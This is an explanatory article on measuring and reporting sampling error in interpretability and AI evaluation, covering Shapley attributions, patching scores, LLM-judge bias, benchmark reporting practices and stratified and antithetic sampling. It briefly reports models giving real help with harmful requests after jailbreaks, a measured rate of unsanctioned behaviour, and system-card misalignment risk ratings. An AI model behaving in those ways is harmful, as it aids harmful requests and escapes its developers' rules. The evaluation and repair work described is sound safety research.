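# Reporting sampling error in interpretability and AI evaluation results

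## What is being estimated and where the error comes from

Sampling error is the difference between a value computed from a sample and the value for the whole population. It affects both interpretability and AI evaluation results. Interpretability researchers try to find out which inputs or internal parts of a model matter for its behavior. Evaluators run a model on test material and count how often it does something, such as answer correctly or break a rule. Both groups examine only some of the possible cases, and a second sample would have given them a somewhat different result.

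Statisticians distinguish the estimand, the quantity being estimated, from the estimator, the rule that turns a sample into an estimate of it. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019), a tutorial for medical statisticians, puts defining the estimand before choosing a method. The order matters because the same data can be used to estimate two estimands, each with its own error bar, as with AI benchmarks.

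### Attributions, patching scores and failure rates

An attribution divides the credit for a model's output among its input features or components. A common choice is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which is a feature's average contribution to the output over all orders in which the features can be added. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, give an example with three players, who can stand for three features. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. Player 1 adds 7 in the four orders where it comes first or second, and 2 (25 minus 23) in the two orders where it comes last, so its Shapley value is (4 × 7 + 2 × 2)/6, or about 5.33.

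Sampling is unnecessary with three features, but the exact calculation requires the output for every subset of the features, and each added feature doubles the number of subsets. With 20 features there are about a million. Researchers therefore draw some orders at random and average the contributions over those. The estimand is the average over all orders, and the sample is the set of orders drawn. Someone who happened to draw only the orders 1-2-3 and 2-1-3 would report 7 for player 1.

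*Shapley in Context* (2026) applies the idea to a language model that reads the risk-factors section of a financial document and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. Each risk heading is one feature, and the published attributions are averages over 30 runs with a 95% interval. *llmSHAP* (2025) describes a further source of chance in language models. The model usually samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same subset of a prompt can produce different outputs.

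Activation patching tests a component by replacing an internal activation, a value the network computes on its way to the output, with its value from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it with two prompts in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with its saved value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. The experiment also needs the unpatched output for comparison, so *PatchLens* (2026) counts three passes through the model. The score is the difference between the patched and unpatched outputs.

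A component's score on a single pair of prompts involves no sampling, and researchers can compute it exactly, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. Sampling error arises when researchers want the component's average effect over all prompts of some type but have only a finite set of pairs. Suppose five pairs give scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 1.0, but five other pairs could easily have given a mean of 0.7 or 1.3. Researchers often use the averaged scores to select a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. If the selection rule keeps connections that score above a threshold, for example, a small shift in one average can change whether a connection is included.

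A behavioural evaluation measures how often a model does something. Evaluators typically sample many transcripts and inspect them with automated tools (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, *PosteriorBench*, 2026). In one test environment in *Propensity Inference* (2026), 188 of 3,093 samples from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, about 6%, showed unsanctioned behaviour. The evaluators sampled both situations and answers, and the estimand might be the probability of such behaviour over all the situations the environment represents and all the answers the model could give in them.

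### Standard error, confidence interval and bootstrap

The standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would have across repeats of the whole study with new samples. One sample is enough to estimate it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, *n*. When each trial either succeeds or fails, and a share *p* fail, the formula becomes √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

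If 30 of 1,000 independent trials fail, the estimated failure rate is 3.0%, and its standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or about 0.54 percentage points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many. At the same failure rate, 4,000 trials would bring it to 0.27 points and 16,000 to about 0.13. One more decimal place of precision takes 100 times as many trials.

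A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, often 95%. The usual method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 1.9% to 4.1%. The 95% describes the method over many repetitions, since any one interval either contains the true rate or does not, and the evaluator cannot tell which. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval actually contains the true value. With few trials or few failures, the usual method's coverage can be well below the stated 95%.

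Relative error is useful for rare behaviour. An error of 0.54 points on a rate of 3.0% is a relative error of 18%. This is close to 1/√30, where 30 is the number of failures, so relative error depends more on the number of failures than on the number of trials. Xun and colleagues sampled 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts from a small model. They chose that number so that a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear about 500 times, which keeps the relative standard error below 5%.

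The same arithmetic applies to attributions. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, gives the standard result that a sampled Shapley value is right on average and has a standard error of *s*/√*M*, where *M* is the number of random orders and *s* is the standard deviation of the contributions across them. For player 1 above, *s* is about 2.4, so 100 orders give a standard error of 0.24 and 400 orders give 0.12. Jansma also checked sampled values against exact ones in a simple climate model with 14 factors, where it was feasible to run all 16,384 combinations. The sampled estimates for carbon dioxide and methane quickly converged to the exact figures. If the researcher uses the same random orders for every feature, the attributions add up exactly to the total change in output, even after a single order, so a correct total is no evidence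 that the individual shares are precise.

The bootstrap can estimate sampling error when there is no convenient formula for it. It redraws a dataset from itself, with replacement, many times and recomputes the result each time to see how much it varies. For the 30 failures in 1,000, about 95% of the redrawn datasets would contain between 20 and 40 failures, which is nearly the interval that the formula gave. Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. Circuit discovery is surely one of those, since its result is a set of connections and a set has no standard deviation. Méloux and colleagues redraw the prompt dataset 100 times and rerun the whole discovery procedure on each version. Any problems in the original data carry over to the redrawn datasets. Morris and colleagues warn that redrawn samples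 represent an infinite population with exactly the characteristics of the original dataset.

### Monte Carlo error, question-sampling error and bias

Monte Carlo error arises because a computation uses a finite number of random draws, such as orderings in a Shapley calculation or a model's answers to a given question. More draws reduce this error, and enough computing power can make it as small as desired. Question-sampling error arises because the test uses only some of the prompts or questions it could have used. Asking the model the same questions again does not reduce it.

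Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model's answers varying between reruns, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The paper describes a case with no prediction noise. Out of 100 true-or-false questions, model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, and each model gives the same answers on every rerun. But if a model has an even chance of knowing the answer to a randomly chosen question, the number it gets right varies from one set of 100 questions to the next with a standard deviation of 5, so a two-question lead is weak evidence that B is better.

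The spread between runs is therefore a poor substitute for the total error, though it is easy to report. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that its standard deviations over three runs leave out the dominant source of uncertainty, the finite problem set. Its 95% interval on a 50-task benchmark is about 26 points wide. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, a single-run score has a total standard error of 0.17, and the choice of questions alone would give a standard error of 0.15. Because the variances add, rather than the standard errors, unlimited reruns would reduce the total only to 0.15.

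More questions would reduce sampling error, but someone has to write and check them. Researchers who run patching experiments often generate their prompts with a template program instead, so new prompts take little more than computing time. However, the templates may not resemble the text the researcher cares about, and generating more prompts from them can't settle whether they do.

Such a mismatch creates a bias, an error that remains as the sample grows because the estimator is wrong on average. Grading errors can also cause bias. Many evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives how the judge's mistakes affect a measured rate. In terms of failures, if the true rate is *θ*, and the judge catches a share *q*₁ of the failures and correctly passes a share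 *q*₀ of the acceptable answers, then the judge's failure rate is on average *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*). If 3% of answers are failures, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the acceptable answers, the measured rate will be about 7.6%. This average doesn't depend on sample size, so even with a million trials the 95% interval would run from about 7.5% to 7.6%, more than four points above the true rate.

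Evaluators can correct for this by having people label some of the answers and using those labels to estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀, and from them *θ*. The labelled set is itself a sample, so it adds its own error. It also has to fit the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing one calibration between two models can make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence.

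The choice of prompts can also bias an estimate. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports error rates on conversations built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and states that the rates are not representative of average production traffic. Such a rate may be a good estimate for hard cases, but it is biased as an estimate for everyday use, and testing ten times as many conversations would not remove the bias. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly caution that patching results do not support claims about the model's behaviour outside the prompt distribution used.

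### A fixed list or a sample of questions

Whether question-sampling error matters depends on what the benchmark is for. Sometimes only the listed questions matter, as in Wang's example of a driving knowledge test with published questions, where a learner needs to know only those answers. More often, the questions represent a wider population of similar questions, and the score is meant as evidence about all of them. Miller bases the whole analysis on this assumption. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed list "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider population "generalized accuracy".

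*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme example of how much the two error bars can differ. In it, a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Every run scores 50%, so the standard error for the fixed list is zero. If the list is a random sample of 100 problems from a wider population, the standard error is 5 points, because another sample might have contained 45 or 55 problems that the model can solve.

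Real benchmarks can come close to this. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent trials therefore gives the wrong interval, both for new problems and for the fixed list. For a model that passes 60% of its runs, that interval would be 4.3 points either side. It should be roughly 9 points for new problems, because five runs on one problem give much less information than one run on each of five problems. For the fixed list it should be roughly 2 points, because lasting differences in difficulty between those problems are not noise. The exact values of both corrected figures depend on how much the answers to each problem vary.

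The choice can determine whether two models count as significantly different. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, compares models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and notes that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Researchers disagree somewhat about which reading suits a comparison. Ye lists comparing two models on the same problems among the uses of the fixed list, whereas Wang holds that on most evaluations people care about the underlying ability, so question-sampling error must be counted. The right reading depends on the wording of the claim. The narrow error bar is enough to say that B scored higher than A on these 99 problems, but saying that B is the better programmer requires the wide one, and most readers will interpret a leaderboard as making the second claim.

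For failure rates in safety work, the wider population is nearly always the relevant one because, as Xun and colleagues observe, people call a deployed model more often and with more varied inputs than its testers did. The same is true of an averaged patching score or a circuit that is supposed to describe a behaviour in general. A Shapley attribution for one document, however, does not estimate anything about a wider population of documents, so its only sampling error is Monte Carlo error.

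The wide error bar assumes that the questions are random draws from the population. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems from the programming site LeetCode, so they call the wider reading of their own data an idealisation. If the builders of a benchmark choose questions because they are recent, easy to grade or simply available, the standard error covers the variation from random sampling but not the effect of that selection.

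## How often published results state their error

Most papers that introduce a language model benchmark compare models without error bars. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 such papers in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 16.0% (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The count for benchmark papers

The review began with 46,114 articles published no later than 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out those that did not fit, leaving 522. Finally, 29 experts reviewed these by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark, or substantially changed an old one, and reported language models' scores on it.

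One reviewer coded each paper using a detailed questionnaire, and a second grouped the answers into a shorter list of options. The 16.0% includes any paper that used an uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results. Bean and colleagues assess GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, as a worked example. Under statistical methods, they note its standard deviations over multiple runs without objection. Some of the 16% may therefore report only the spread between runs, and the share with the wide error bar is probably lower.

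Coding mistakes are a bigger worry for this figure than sampling error, because the reviewers tried to include every eligible paper from those conferences. If the 445 papers were a random sample from a larger literature, the 95% interval would be about 12.6% to 19.4%. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement across 30 questions was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer for roughly 76% of papers. Agreement may have been better on this question, since spotting an error bar is surely easier than judging whether a definition is contested, as another question required. The reviewers would have to have made a great many mistakes for the true figure to be a majority rather than 16%.

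The same review found that only 7.0% of the papers chose their benchmark questions entirely by random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on readily accessible datasets. The assumption of random draws behind the wide error bar is therefore often doubtful, even where researchers do compute one.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark papers give the sample size, justify its statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size) and attach an uncertainty estimate to every primary score. Their count leaves out papers that only use existing benchmarks, benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and interpretability research. Méloux and colleagues complain that circuit results lack uncertainty estimates, but they don't report how often. A count for interpretability would need to record more than whether a result has an error bar, because single-document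 attributions and circuits need different kinds of error bars.

### The NeurIPS checklist

Since 2021, NeurIPS, one of the six conferences, has had authors fill in a checklist about their paper. They answer each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" with a short justification, and one question concerns error bars.

The wording has changed over the years. In the 2021 version, quoted by the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2025) in *standard error of what now*, the question was whether authors had reported error bars, with repeated runs using different random seeds as the example. In 2023 the organisers added "other information about the statistical significance" as an alternative. The 2026 version specifies that the error bars should be "suitably and correctly defined". Recht considers the 2021 question fair because so many machine-learning methods involve randomness and it is useful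 to know whether a result is stable. He sees the later additions as statistics creeping into a field that had done well without it.

The seed example suits experiments in which researchers train a model several times. It is less helpful for evaluating a finished model, where the larger error often comes from the choice of questions. An author who takes the example literally can answer "yes" after reporting only the spread between runs, or "no" because nothing in the experiment was random.

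Answering "no" on the NeurIPS checklist carries little penalty. When it introduced the checklist, NeurIPS (2021) promised to tell reviewers that "no" is acceptable for some questions and that authors deserve credit for candour. The instructions, in a copy titled *paper information checklist*, state that "no" is generally not grounds for rejection, and give the example that error bars would have taken too much computing as a proper justification. NeurIPS (2026) gives reviewers in its evaluations and datasets track a similar reminder and suggests that they use the checklist when preparing their reviews.

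This leniency encourages honest answers, but it also means the checklist records whether authors report error without requiring them to. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes the organisers' trial of a language model that commented on authors' draft answers before submission. In a survey, 35 respondents described specific changes they had made or planned. The most common complaint, from 20 of 52 respondents, was inaccuracy, and 14 found the model too strict. These figures cover the whole checklist, so they do not show whether error reporting improved. Even a tally of answers to the error-bar question would be hard to interpret, because a "yes" may refer to any source of error.

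### PatchBench and its exact scores

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, October 2026) answers "No" and gives reasons. It tested methods for repairing jailbreak failures, in which a model gives real help with a harmful request. The researchers ran eight open models on 15,314 prompts, filtered and ranked the harmful answers, and picked by hand the 50 most significant failures of each model. They call the repair methods activation patching, but these methods add a vector to the model's activations to push it towards refusing, unlike the patching in the landmark experiments.

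For every failure, a language model wrote 29 neighbouring prompts. Nineteen are harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten are harmless prompts that share the original's structure or key words. The correction score is the percentage of harmful prompts, including the original, that the repaired model refuses. The preservation score is the percentage of harmless prompts that it does not refuse. Canesse and colleagues computed both scores for four repair methods on each of four models.

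Their defence is that these scores are exact, because the 50 failures and their neighbours are fixed, one classifier labels every answer, and the model decodes deterministically, always choosing the most likely next word. Anyone who repeated the test would therefore get the same numbers, as with accuracy on a fixed benchmark. They add that the variation that matters for their claims is between models, methods and kinds of harmless prompt, which they report.

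This is correct for the 50 listed failures. There is no Monte Carlo error, so error bars over random seeds would have zero width. However, the paper also draws conclusions about the methods, for example that AlphaSteer and AdaSteer strike a better balance on most models than AST, a simpler method. A developer choosing between repair methods wants to know how they will perform on failures not yet found. For that purpose the 50 failures are a sample, so the scores have question-sampling error.

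The published scores allow a rough estimate of the sampling error. On the model Mistral 7B, AlphaSteer has a correction score of 73.2 and AdaSteer 77.2. Each score summarises 1,000 answers, 20 for each of 50 failures. If the 20 answers for each failure were independent, the standard error of AlphaSteer's score would be about 1.4 points. If they always had the same result, there would in effect be only 50 observations, and the standard error would be about 6.3 points. The actual standard error is presumably between these values, so the four-point gap could be real or just noise. Both methods were tested on the same failures, so the standard error of the gap may be smaller than the separate errors suggest. Researchers with the scores for each failure could estimate it by bootstrapping the 50 failures, without running any model again.

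An appendix to the paper contains a partial test. Canesse and colleagues had written the neighbouring prompts with the model Mistral Large, and they repeated the evaluation with neighbours written by GPT-4o. These are some of the results:

| Model and method | Score | Mistral Large neighbours | GPT-4o neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, AlphaSteer | Correction | 73.2 | 82.6 |
| Mistral 7B, AdaSteer | Correction | 77.2 | 75.8 |
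| Llama 8B, CAST | Preservation | 70.8 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 4B, CAST | Preservation | 76.8 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 4B, AST | Preservation | 28.4 | 28.6 |

Of the 32 scores for repaired models, seven changed by more than five points. On Mistral 7B, AlphaSteer went from four points behind AdaSteer to almost seven ahead. Canesse and colleagues call the differences marginal and correctly point out that the ranking of the methods stays the same when they average over the four models. But someone choosing a repair for Mistral 7B would pick a different method depending on which model had written the test prompts. The comparison is an imperfect measure of sampling error, because GPT-4o may write systematically different prompts and the 50 original failures did not change.

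The paper's main finding, that a repair can seriously damage responses to harmless requests, rests on a much larger gap. On Gemma 4B, AST and AdaSteer correct harmful answers about equally well, but AST's preservation score is 58 points lower. Sampling error could hardly explain that difference, even on the most pessimistic assumption about the 50 failures. The evidence for the main finding is therefore strong, but the finer rankings are uncertain.

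An error bar would still not account for how the researchers chose the failures. They picked severe ones, so the results may not carry over to milder ones. The scores also count the classifier's labels, which can be wrong. In a check on 202 answers, the classifier missed 11 of the 78 refusals that human annotators identified, or 14%. Canesse and colleagues argue that this bias applies equally to all methods. Yet on the model Qwen 3B, the classifier labelled 95.6% of AST's answers to harmful prompts as refusals. If it had missed 14% of refusals there, it could have recorded only about 86%, even if every answer was a refusal. The miss rate, and therefore the bias, probably differs between settings.

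### System cards and official guidance

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, which describe a model and its pre-release tests. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's official advice, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, tells evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and potential sources of error, along with the exact model configuration and the purpose of the test.

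Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives recommendations on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations, which inform the decision whether a model is ready to deploy. It explains that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on a set of tests someone built. "Safer" in this sense is a claim about the difference between two estimates. Suppose the old model fails 30 of 1,000 randomly chosen test prompts and the new one fails 20 of another 1,000. The failure rate has dropped by one percentage point, but the standard error of the difference is 0.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from an increase of 0.4 points to a decrease of 2.4. The new model may therefore be no safer, even though it scored better. Testing both models on the same prompts would usually narrow the interval.

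System cards also express uncertainty that does not come from sampling. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and attributes the change to increased uncertainty after disclosures about the models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The company also holds its judgement about biological weapons "with some uncertainty". These are expert judgements about several kinds of evidence, so running more tests would not produce confidence intervals for them.

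When a card gives counts, readers can work out some of the sampling error themselves. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the next card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, on an exercise in which participants used the model to work on biological and rare-earth scenarios. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said that the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model's help. The quoted lines give no interval, but the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, is about 57% to 93% for the first group and 64% to 97% for the second. These ranges may be too narrow, because some participants worked in teams and teammates' answers are unlikely to be independent.

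Readers can't calculate the sampling error of another result in the same passage. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken an average of 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Calculating the error of an average, unlike that of a share, requires the spread as well as the sample size. The quoted lines give neither, so a reader can't tell whether the rise reflects a better model or different submissions and graders. Mowshowitz selected these lines for a commentary, and the card may well report more elsewhere.

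Even when a card shows a range, readers need to be told what it means. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's score on an index combining many benchmarks has large error bars. It also reports that capabilities had accelerated by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.28, depending on the date the analysts chose as the start of the acceleration. The second range is useful, but it comes from analyzing the same data with different start dates. It isn't a confidence interval, and new data could give a factor outside it.

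A few passages from one company's cards cannot establish how often developers report sampling error. An audit would need to cover whole cards from several developers and record, for each headline result, the number of test items, the number of runs per item, the interval and the source of error it covers. Bean and colleagues' review shows that hundreds of documents can be coded this way. Mowshowitz notes that readers do not know what higher score on the biological exercise would have changed Anthropic's assessment. Without a stated threshold, even a well-defined interval can't show how close the result came to changing the decision.

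## Why stratified, antithetic and control-variate sampling reduce error

Halving a standard error by running more trials takes four times as many trials. A better sampling design can reduce the error without adding any. *Variance Reduction Techniques*, a textbook chapter, says the greatest gains come from exploiting specific features of a problem. Researchers therefore need to know something about the problem beforehand, such as which prompts are risky, and some designs increase the error if they are mistaken.

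### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, an evaluator divides the prompts into groups (strata), tests a sample from each, and weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of the population. If group *h* makes up a share *W*ₕ of the prompts and fails at an observed rate *p̂*ₕ, the estimate is Σ *W*ₕ*p̂*ₕ. The samples from different groups are independent, so their variances add:

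Variance = Σ *W*ₕ²*σ*ₕ²/*n*ₕ

Here *n*ₕ is the number of trials in the group and *σ*ₕ is the standard deviation of a single outcome within it, which is √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)) when each trial passes or fails. Differences between the groups do not appear in the formula because the evaluator has fixed how many trials each group gets. In a simple random sample, the mix of groups varies by chance, which adds to the error.

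Suppose 80% of prompts are ordinary and fail 1% of the time, while 20% are risky and fail 30% of the time. The overall failure rate is 6.8%. The evaluator can run 1,000 trials, each on a fresh prompt. With simple random sampling, the standard error is √(0.068 × 0.932/1,000), or 0.80 percentage points.

Proportional allocation gives each group its share of the trials, here 800 and 200. The variance becomes Σ *W*ₕ*σ*ₕ²/*n*, and the standard error falls to 0.71 points. The variance of a simple random sample is larger by Σ *W*ₕ(*p*ₕ − *p*)²/*n*, where *p* is the overall rate. This term cannot be negative, so in a large population proportional allocation never has a higher variance than simple random sampling. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) restates this textbook result. The term is zero if all the groups fail equally often, so grouping prompts by topic or length helps only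 if failure rates differ between the groups.

Neyman allocation puts more trials where outcomes vary more. As Morikawa, Pervin and Kim show in *TS-Neyman* (2026), an extra trial in group *h* lowers the variance in proportion to *W*ₕ²*σ*ₕ²/(*n*ₕ(*n*ₕ + 1)). Moving trials to the group with the larger reduction therefore lowers the total variance until the reductions are about equal, which happens when *n*ₕ is proportional to *W*ₕ*σ*ₕ. The variance is then (Σ *W*ₕ*σ*ₕ)²/*n*. In the example, *W*ₕ*σ*ₕ is 0.080 for ordinary prompts and 0.092 for risky ones, so they get 465 and 535 trials. The standard error is 0.54 points, which a simple random sample would need about 2,160 trials to match.

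If trials differ in cost, Morikawa and colleagues divide each group's weight by the square root of its cost per trial. Risky prompts that cost four times as much to grade would get half the weight they otherwise would.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives both allocations from one minimisation problem. Neyman allocation minimises the variance, while proportional allocation minimises an error bound that holds however much outcomes vary within the groups. Proportional allocation is therefore a sensible default for an evaluator who knows only the group sizes.

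Neyman allocation requires the standard deviations, which the evaluator has to guess before testing. If the evaluator swaps the two groups' standard deviations in the example, the ordinary prompts get 949 trials and the risky ones 51. The standard error is then 1.31 points, no better than that of a simple random sample of about 370 trials.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, limit this risk. They run a smaller model ten times on each question and use the agreement among its answers to guess how variable the larger model's results will be. They then add 0.75 to every guessed standard deviation. A pass-or-fail outcome cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the allocation always stays fairly close to proportional. Applying their rule to the example gives up some of the gain from a correct guess, but a complete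 mix-up does no worse than simple random sampling:

| Design | Ordinary prompts tested | Risky prompts tested | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 800 | about 200 | 0.80 |
| Proportional | 800 | 200 | 0.71 |
| Neyman, correct guesses | 465 | 535 | 0.54 |
| Neyman, guesses swapped | 949 | 51 | 1.31 |
| Neyman plus 0.75, correct guesses | 738 | 262 | 0.64 |
| Neyman plus 0.75, guesses swapped | 851 | 149 | 0.80 |

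Estimating each group's standard deviation from a small pilot is risky. Ten pilot trials on ordinary prompts have a 90% chance of producing no failures. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and an evaluator who trusts it will run all the remaining trials on risky prompts. The estimated failure rate for ordinary prompts stays at zero, so the overall estimate centres on 6.0% instead of 6.8%. The usual formula gives a standard error of only 0.29 percentage points, and the 95% interval misses the true rate nearly four times in five. In tests by Morikawa and colleagues, allocation rules that relied on sparse pilots could do worse by more than a factor of ten. Their method randomly draws a plausible variance for each group, given the data so far, and assigns the next trial to the group where the gain would be largest. A group with few trials has a wide range of plausible variances, so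 it keeps getting some trials.

To compute a valid standard error, the evaluator puts each group's sample variance into the variance formula and takes the square root. This requires at least two trials per group. The evaluator must also keep the weights when estimating the failure rate. With Neyman allocation, about 16.5% of the 1,000 trials in the example would fail because the design tests so many risky prompts, so reporting that figure as the failure rate would be a serious mistake.

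Liu and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is right on average for any allocation that tests every group, provided that the results being estimated do not influence the allocation. If the results do influence it, as in the pilot example, the formula needs further justification. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the distribution of their adaptive estimate approaches a normal distribution with the variance of an ideal Neyman allocation. Their result holds for large samples, so it does not justify a design that stops testing a group after ten trials.

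The formula also depends on what the evaluator is estimating. Suppose the evaluator only wants the rate for a fixed list of prompts, each prompt has one fixed outcome, and no prompt is tested twice. Each group's term is then multiplied by 1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ, where *N*ₕ is the number of listed prompts in the group, so testing half of a group halves its contribution to the variance. This reduction doesn't apply when estimating the rate for a wider population.

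None of these standard errors accounts for a mistake in the group shares. If risky prompts actually make up 25% of use, the true failure rate is 8.25%, but the estimate still centres on 6.8% however many trials are run.

Minimising the variance may also be the wrong goal. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers tests that collect labels one at a time until there is enough evidence to decide on an update. In these tests, Neyman allocation can assign too few labels to the prompts that most limit how fast evidence accumulates. In one example, it labels one prompt about a sixth as often as another.

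### Antithetic sampling

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values from random orders of features. For each order, the researcher starts with no features, adds them one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. In the three-player game from Rozemberczki and colleagues, the order 3-2-1 raises the total from 0 to 14, then 23, then 25, so player 3 contributes 14, player 2 contributes 9 and player 1 contributes 2. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) note in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that one order gives a contribution for each of *d* features from only *d* + 1 outputs, because the output after one step is also the starting point for the next.

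A simple antithetic version follows each random order with its reverse, so features that came early in the first order come late in the second. The reverse of 3-2-1 is 1-2-3, in which players 1, 2 and 3 contribute 7, 11 and 7, respectively. The two orders share the outputs for no features and for all features, so a pair requires 2*d* outputs.

The benefit depends on the correlation *ρ* between a feature's contributions in an order and in its reverse. Both contributions have the same variance *σ*², so their average has variance (*σ*² + *σ*² + 2*ρσ*²)/4, or *σ*²(1 + *ρ*)/2. A researcher who uses *M* orders has *M*/2 independent pairs, and the variance of the final estimate is

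*σ*²(1 + *ρ*)/*M*

as Illés and Kerényi derive in *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling* (2019). With *M* independent orders it would be *σ*²/*M*. Pairing therefore reduces the error if *ρ* is negative and increases it if *ρ* is positive.

For player 1, the three possible pairs have averages of 4.5, 4.5 and 7, and *ρ* is −0.5. Fifty pairs give a standard error of 0.17, compared with 0.24 for 100 independent orders.

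A single pair gives the exact Shapley values if features interact at most two at a time. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, supply the proof, after finding the claim without one in the manual for a popular software package. Suppose the output for a set of features is a constant, plus an effect *a*ⱼ for each feature *j* in the set, plus an interaction *b*ⱼₖ for each pair of features *j* and *k* in the set. When feature *j* joins the features that precede it, the output changes by *a*ⱼ plus the sum of *b*ⱼₖ over those preceding features. In the reverse order, the features that precede *j* are exactly the ones that followed it before. Every other feature therefore precedes *j* in one order of the pair and follows it in the other. Adding the two contributions gives 2*a*ⱼ plus the sum of *b*ⱼₖ over all other features, and the pair's average is

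*a*ⱼ + ½ Σ *b*ⱼₖ

This is the same for every pair. The Shapley value is the average over all pairs, so each pair must equal it.

The three-player game does not meet the condition because it has a three-way interaction of −5. The individual and pairwise effects imply a total of 30, but the three players together earn 25. If the total were 30, player 2 would contribute 11 when it came before player 3 and 9 when it came after. Every pair would contain one 11 and one 9, so its average would always be 10.

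A pair of orders can give exact values for only some of the features. Mayer and Wüthrich constructed a function of five features in which the first two interact only with each other. One pair gave those two features their exact values, −0.8153 and −0.1830. The other three had more complicated interactions, and the same pair gave the fourth feature 1.4810 instead of its true value, 0.5998. The proof also assumes that the same features always produce the same output. A language model that samples its words adds noise that pairing doesn't remove.

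Pairing increases the error when a feature contributes a lot both early and late in the order. For example, a model with three interchangeable features might output 0 with none of them, 6 with any one or two, and 12 with all three. A feature contributes 6 if it comes first or last and 0 if it comes in the middle, so its Shapley value is 4. Reversing the order swaps the first and last features but leaves the middle one where it was. The second contribution is therefore always identical to the first, so *ρ* is 1. Two paired orders give only the precision of one, and the standard error is √2, or about 1.41, times what the same number of independent orders would give.

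*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation. Any function of a set of features is the sum of an even part and an odd part. The even part has the same value for a set and for its complement (all the features not in the set), while the odd part has the opposite sign for the complement. The paper shows that Shapley values depend only on the odd part. When a researcher averages an order with its reverse, the even part's contributions cancel exactly and the odd part's contributions repeat. Pairing therefore reduces the error if the even part causes more than half of the variance in a feature's contributions, and increases the error if it causes less than half. The even part causes 75% of the variance for player 1 and none in the example with interchangeable features.

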